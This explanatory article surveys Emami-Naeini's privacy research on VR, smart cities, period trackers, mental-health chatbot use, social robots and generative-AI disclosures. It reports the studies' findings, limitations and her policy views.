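Only 16 participants had taken any steps to protect themselves, and many of the rest did not know what to do. The researchers counted women who had never used an app among those who had done nothing, so app users may be somewhat more careful than this suggests. Emami-Naeini told Duke Today (2024) that the team's main recommendation was for app companies to be more transparent. That would help women choose an app but would not stop the police from demanding data a company already has.

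Parents make many of the choices about virtual reality (VR) for their children, who often know the technology better than their parents do. A headset tracks the wearer's movements and sometimes their eyes, and popular apps let children talk to strangers. *Understanding Parents' Perceptions and Practices Toward Children's Security and Privacy* (2024) is based on interviews with 20 American parents whose children used VR at home. Cao and Emami-Naeini did the study with Abhinaya S.B. and Anupam Das of North Carolina State University. Of the 25 children whose ages the parents gave, 17 were 13 or younger, though most VR products are designed for older users.

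When the interviewers first asked about the risks of VR in general, almost no parents mentioned security or privacy. They talked about eyesight, children running into furniture, bullying and predators. When the interviewers then raised security and privacy, about half said they had never thought about them in connection with VR. Many considered them problems for the future, since relatively few people used VR yet.

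Once prompted, most parents worried more about what children might tell strangers than about what companies collect. One parent had often heard children share private details in public virtual rooms, which he compared to "standing on the street corner and shouting it." Parents knew that headsets could collect data about the body, but they struggled to say what harm would follow. Parents who worked in technology tended to worry more about companies.

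Parents mostly relied on talking to their children. Few used parental controls, largely because they found them technically difficult. The researchers recommended better guidance from VR companies, closer supervision by governments and safety lessons that compare virtual places to physical ones.

The interviewers heard no new ideas after the sixteenth parent, which suggests they had covered the main views among parents like these. But the sample was unusual, since 14 of the 20 were fathers and at least seven worked for technology companies. If even these parents had given the subject little thought, other parents have probably given it less. The researchers did not interview any children, partly to avoid exposing their private lives to their parents.

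### What people wanted

| Setting | Prominent worries | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Video calls | Being seen or overheard at home | A say in whether the camera is on |
| Voice assistants | Sales pitches and commands that fail | Short replies that do what they asked |
| Smart cities | Video of people, and discrimination | Notice of who gets the data, and ways to opt out |
| Period trackers | Police access | Deletion, encryption and choice over what to share |
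| Children's VR | Strangers | Help from schools, companies and governments |

In most of these settings, people wanted both information and control, but they differed on whom to trust. Participants in the smart-city survey were less concerned about police having their data than about insurers or the general public having it, while those in the period-tracking survey worried most about the police. Both surveys recruited Americans on Prolific, so the difference is most likely due to what police might do with the data. They might use streetlamp footage to solve a crime against a participant, but use a record of her periods to prosecute her. Still, several participants in the smart-city survey, mostly people of color, feared that police would misuse the footage against their communities.

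People also seem to worry most about harms they can picture. The parents could describe what a stranger might do with a child's address but not what a company would do with eye-tracking data. Many of the women who thought the abortion ruling made little difference could not see how their app's data would affect them. If this is right, a notice that lists only what a company collects will leave many people unmoved, so notices should also explain what could happen as a result.

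Information about data collection is also less useful when people cannot refuse the collection. In the smart-city survey, 18 of the 348 participants said that if they could not stop it, knowing where the sensors were might at least help them avoid it. However, people would find it hard to avoid a sensor on their own street.

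## Research and public views on AI products

At Duke, Emami-Naeini and her students have studied why people confide in chatbots, what they think happens to the information afterwards, and what they would like companies to tell them.

### Chatbots used for mental health

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, are conversational AI products that are not built for a single use like therapy. Many people still use chatbots for emotional problems. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, 22 percent of American adults and 13 percent of Americans under 18 have used one for mental health advice.

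For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. The four researchers, all at Duke, held the interviews in August and September 2024 and published the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in Seattle a year later.

The researchers recruited on Prolific and left the word "privacy" out of the advertisement and screening survey to avoid attracting mainly people already worried about it. They also left "mental health support" undefined, because people who associate the phrase with stigma might have decided their own chats did not count. The interviewers asked how people used their chatbot and why they had chosen it before raising security or privacy.

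Three researchers first read the same few transcripts and tagged passages with codes, short labels for the ideas in them. They merged their codes into one codebook, divided up the remaining transcripts, and met to check samples and settle disagreements. The last four interviews added no new codes, which suggests that the researchers had found the main ideas among people like those interviewed.

About half of the interviewees said professional care was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. Some lived in rural areas or had no friends to talk to, and one felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT because it was not a person and would not judge her. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, and five worried about hackers. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, but none of the interviewees wanted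 to stop using the chatbots.

In Duke University's *Dangerous Helpers*, an interview after the symposium, Emami-Naeini added that some participants who had experienced domestic violence chose a general-purpose chatbot because an app made for mental health might have alerted their abuser. She said that sharing a ChatGPT account is also dangerous, because the abuser could ask the chatbot what it had learned about the other person.

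### Why HIPAA usually does not apply

Seven of the 21 interviewees believed that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA protected their chats. One had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that the terms she accepted for ChatGPT contained something similar. Another expected the same protection from a chatbot as from a counselor because the information is equally sensitive.

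That may be a good argument for changing the law, but HIPAA applies only to certain organizations, which generally don't include chatbot companies or the makers of period-tracking apps. OpenAI has no duty under HIPAA to protect what a patient tells ChatGPT at home about panic attacks, even though a therapist must protect notes about the same attacks. This can change if a hospital or clinic supplies the chatbot.

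Emami-Naeini told the Duke Endowment that a majority of participants held this mistaken belief, but the paper reports a third. Even if the 21 participants had been a random sample of such users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 55 percent, and Prolific's users are not a random sample.

The law has changed since the interviews, but the belief is still incorrect. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) list several new state laws in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. California requires chatbots to have suicide-prevention protocols, Illinois and Nevada ban AI from providing mental health treatment, and New York requires AI companions that respond to emotions to notify their users. These laws mainly target products that claim to offer mental health services and licensed professionals who use them, so they have little effect on an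 ordinary conversation with ChatGPT about depression.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which Kwesi and colleagues describe as part of a move to formalize uses that people had already invented. The same month, Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, settled the first group of lawsuits alleging that such chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides.

### Empathy and "intangible vulnerability"

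In the 2025 paper, Kwesi and colleagues argue that interviewees confused a chatbot's apparent empathy with accountability. A sympathetic therapist also has a license to lose and a legal duty of confidentiality, but a chatbot can sound sympathetic without either. Interviewees called their chatbots personal and nonjudgmental, and some assumed that legal protections applied, but the interviews cannot show that the first belief led to the second.

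A later study from the lab suggests that people can know a chatbot's empathy is artificial and still confide in it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) conducted interviews in summer 2025 with 21 people who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Almost all described it as a programmed imitation, and most said a chatbot could neither share their feelings nor care about them. But they told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it seemed to understand their situation in depth and gave useful advice. A reminder that the chatbot is not human would probably have little effect on people like these. However, the interviewers had asked them to define empathy, which may have made them more skeptical than they are during an upsetting conversation.

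The 2025 paper uses "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people treat emotional disclosures as less in need of protection than financial or location data, even when the disclosures are very personal. One man told his chatbot about struggles with his weight that he did not want to burden his wife with. He worried about hackers mainly if they might get a credit card number or learn where his children went to school, and he could not easily imagine what anyone would do with his feelings about his body.

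However, one woman felt less safe the more deeply she described her emotions, though she continued because she felt the benefits outweighed the risks. It is reasonable to guard a card number closely, since a thief can use it the same day, but exposed emotional information can also cause harm. An employer who learned of an applicant's anxiety could reject them for it, and the applicant might never find out why.

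Ten of the 21 people tried to protect their privacy. Most removed names and other identifying details, and one asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old woman in a book. These precautions may protect people less than they expect. Emami-Naeini told Duke University that a few pieces of information can be enough to identify someone, especially in an area with few mental health services. The other 11 took no precautions. Some trusted the company, some thought resistance was pointless, and some hoped their data would improve the chatbot for others.

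### Which controls would help

Kwesi and colleagues recommend that chatbots warn users when a conversation turns to emotional distress, that companies store chats only briefly unless the user asks for longer, and that outside auditors check how companies handle the data. Nine interviewees had asked for chatbots that would recognize mental health conversations and offer privacy options. The researchers did not test any of these ideas.

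In the 2026 follow-up, Kwesi and colleagues measured reactions to existing security and privacy controls. They found nine kinds of control in the 87 chatbot apps they examined, then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each person rated four of the controls on how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they would feel and how well they thought it would support them.

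Options to delete conversations or a whole account had the largest positive effect. Opting out of model training and processing chats on the user's own device had smaller effects, and participants found both hard to understand. Although less popular than deletion, on-device processing may protect people better because the company need never receive the conversation. Many participants doubted that deletion would remove everything, including what the company had already inferred about them.

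Multi-factor authentication made people feel more protected but less willing to use the chatbot, because it adds a step when someone is already upset. In the label research, buyers reacted similarly to it on smart speakers. The survey respondents were only imagining the chatbots, however, and people in distress may behave differently.

### Robots in the home

Social robots converse like chatbots, have cameras and microphones like smart devices, and can move around the house. For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans in March and April 2024. All owned a smart home device and had used a chatbot, but about half had never heard of social robots.

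The researchers combined the features of five robots sold on Amazon into one description. They told interviewees that a company wanted feedback on it, so that people would take the robot seriously, and explained the deception afterwards. The interviewees considered seven situations, four about who would use the robot and three about its purpose.

- **For themselves:** most had little or no concern about privacy or security.
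- **For a child:** most had concerns, such as a camera recording the child changing clothes. A few feared that a robot friend would harm social development.
- **For an older relative:** most were comfortable, but about half doubted that the relative could use it or would agree to.
- **For a shared household:** about half worried that other people in the home could see their data.
- **For education or medical care:** they worried mainly about wrong answers and unreliable decisions.
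- **For therapy:** about half thought it would work less well than a human therapist.

None of the interviewees mentioned memorization, in which an AI model retains details from its training data and may reveal them to someone else. They mostly understood the robot by comparing it with Alexa or ChatGPT, so they tended to notice risks they already knew from those products. Some wanted a light or sound when the robot was recording, and a few wanted a way to cover the sensors or review and delete recordings. Those worried about children most often asked for parental controls.

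One interviewee assumed that HIPAA would cover a robot used for health care, but the law has the same limits for robots as for chatbots. The federal children's privacy law restricts collecting data from children under 13, but not collecting data about them, which a robot might do while a parent is using it.

The most reassuring answers are the least reliable, because the adults who expected a robot to be good for their parents were mostly under 65, and Bell and colleagues interviewed no children. Every interviewee also heard the situations in the same order, so earlier situations may have influenced later answers.

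### What people want AI companies to tell them

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, investigated why AI companies' existing disclosures about how they handle people's data have so little effect. They interviewed 21 American users between August and October 2025, and 20 of the participants also sketched the disclosures they would like. The researchers presented the results at the 2026 Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security. One of the researchers works at Google, which helped fund the study and makes Gemini, the tool five participants used most.

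Seven participants brought up security or privacy without prompting when they explained how they chose an AI tool, but ten said the information they needed was missing or unusable when they were choosing. Most had consulted official documents, usually skimming them, and two had asked an AI tool for a summary. Some could not tell what they had agreed to, and eight did not believe what companies said. One woman had cut back on ChatGPT after learning that people's chats had appeared in Google's search results, which also made her doubt other companies' promises.

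Participants instead relied on a tool's popularity, mentioned by fourteen, whether it suited their needs, mentioned by twelve, and its price, mentioned by seven. Ten of the fourteen also took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. One reasoned that if he had a problem with ChatGPT, everybody else would too. A company with many users can still keep chats for years or train models on them, although a large company may have more to lose from a scandal.

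Uncertainty mattered more once people were using a tool. About half of the participants felt uneasy about using AI for sensitive matters such as legal problems or unpublished scripts, and three used some tools less or stopped using them. Cao and colleagues grouped participants' ideas for better disclosures into five design dimensions.

| Dimension | What participants wanted |
|---|---|
| Modality (the form of the information) | Labels to read at a glance, plus a way to ask questions |
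| Granularity (the amount of detail) | A short summary before choosing a tool, then detailed controls, some for a single session |
| Explainability and reflectiveness | An explanation of what a setting does, and a chance to reconsider before it takes effect |
| Findability | A clearly marked place for privacy information and settings |
| Timing | Notices at sign-up, each time the app opens or permanently on screen |

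The first two rows resemble the layered label for smart devices. But a chatbot needs more than a label shown when people choose it, because the same person may ask it for a recipe and later for legal advice. Participants mostly wanted to know who would receive their data. A few also wanted independent evaluations.

These are preferences, and the researchers did not test whether the designs would change what people understand or do. Asking participants to sketch an interface also encouraged them to think of interfaces rather than, say, a ban on selling chats. Each of the four interview studies recruited about 20 Americans through Prolific, so the findings may not hold for the wider public or people in other countries.

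### Her public views on AI

In interviews, Emami-Naeini has mostly discussed harm to people who use AI products, such as the leak of a record of someone's depression. She told Duke University that many people assume AI tools are safer than they are, often because they trust regulations or companies too much. She said people also overlook risks when they like what a product does. For example, Alexa's constant listening once alarmed people, but they now accept it in other products.

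She does not blame users or tell them to stop. She said participants in the mental health study had received real comfort from ChatGPT, and that going without it might be much more harmful. Her view fits the interviews, in which many people had no affordable therapist to return to. The study did not examine whether chatbots are effective or safe as therapy.

Emami-Naeini told the Duke Endowment that AI would not replace people, "at least not anytime soon," but that it could severely harm them in the meantime. She wants companies to treat health conversations differently from games or schoolwork. She hopes that app stores, which already show privacy labels, will tell users what data an AI product uses for training, how the company handles that data, what the risks are and whether users have any control. People could then compare products before installing one, but this information would need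 outside checks for the same reason the device label does.

Her lab is also planning a tool to give chatbot users what she calls "informed agency." It would tell people what they need to know about privacy and let them decide what to share before they turn to a chatbot in distress, for example when they first use ChatGPT. Kwesi is continuing this work. The lab is also working with experts in social science and language processing to explore related features, including a warning before someone submits sensitive information and a private mode that turns on automatically. Emami-Naeini told Duke University that removing personal details can also make the chatbot's answer less helpful. Someone who hides that they live with an abusive partner may get useless or even dangerous advice.

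She is working with Duke's School of Medicine to study what patients should be told about AI in their care. Many patients, particularly those from marginalized communities, are wary of these systems but do not know what to ask about them. The researchers aim to design disclosures that help patients ask the right questions and help doctors explain decisions that involve AI. Patients may have less choice than chatbot users because the hospital usually selects the software.

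One objection to disclosure is that it relies on users to act on it, and Emami-Naeini's own studies provide much of the evidence. Thirteen of the 21 people in the mental health study never read privacy policies, and half had not changed basic privacy settings. Eleven thought that companies were chiefly responsible for protecting their data. Kwesi and colleagues make the same criticism of California's consumer privacy law, which lets people opt out of some data sales but depends on them to know about the option and use it. They also doubt that teaching people about digital privacy would be enough, since someone in distress may not apply what they have learned.

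Emami-Naeini proposes making disclosures easier to use and relying on them less. She told the Duke Endowment that people need to be better informed, but not through more policies that nobody reads. In their papers, she and her coauthors call for independent audits and for products that are private by default, with detailed controls for those who want them. For example, a chatbot that deletes conversations after a short time unless the user chooses otherwise protects even people who never open the settings.

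This position is stronger than a case for disclosure alone, but companies have little reason to adopt such defaults if they benefit from keeping the data. Emami-Naeini has similarly told the Duke Endowment that manufacturers have little incentive to care about transparency if the government does not.
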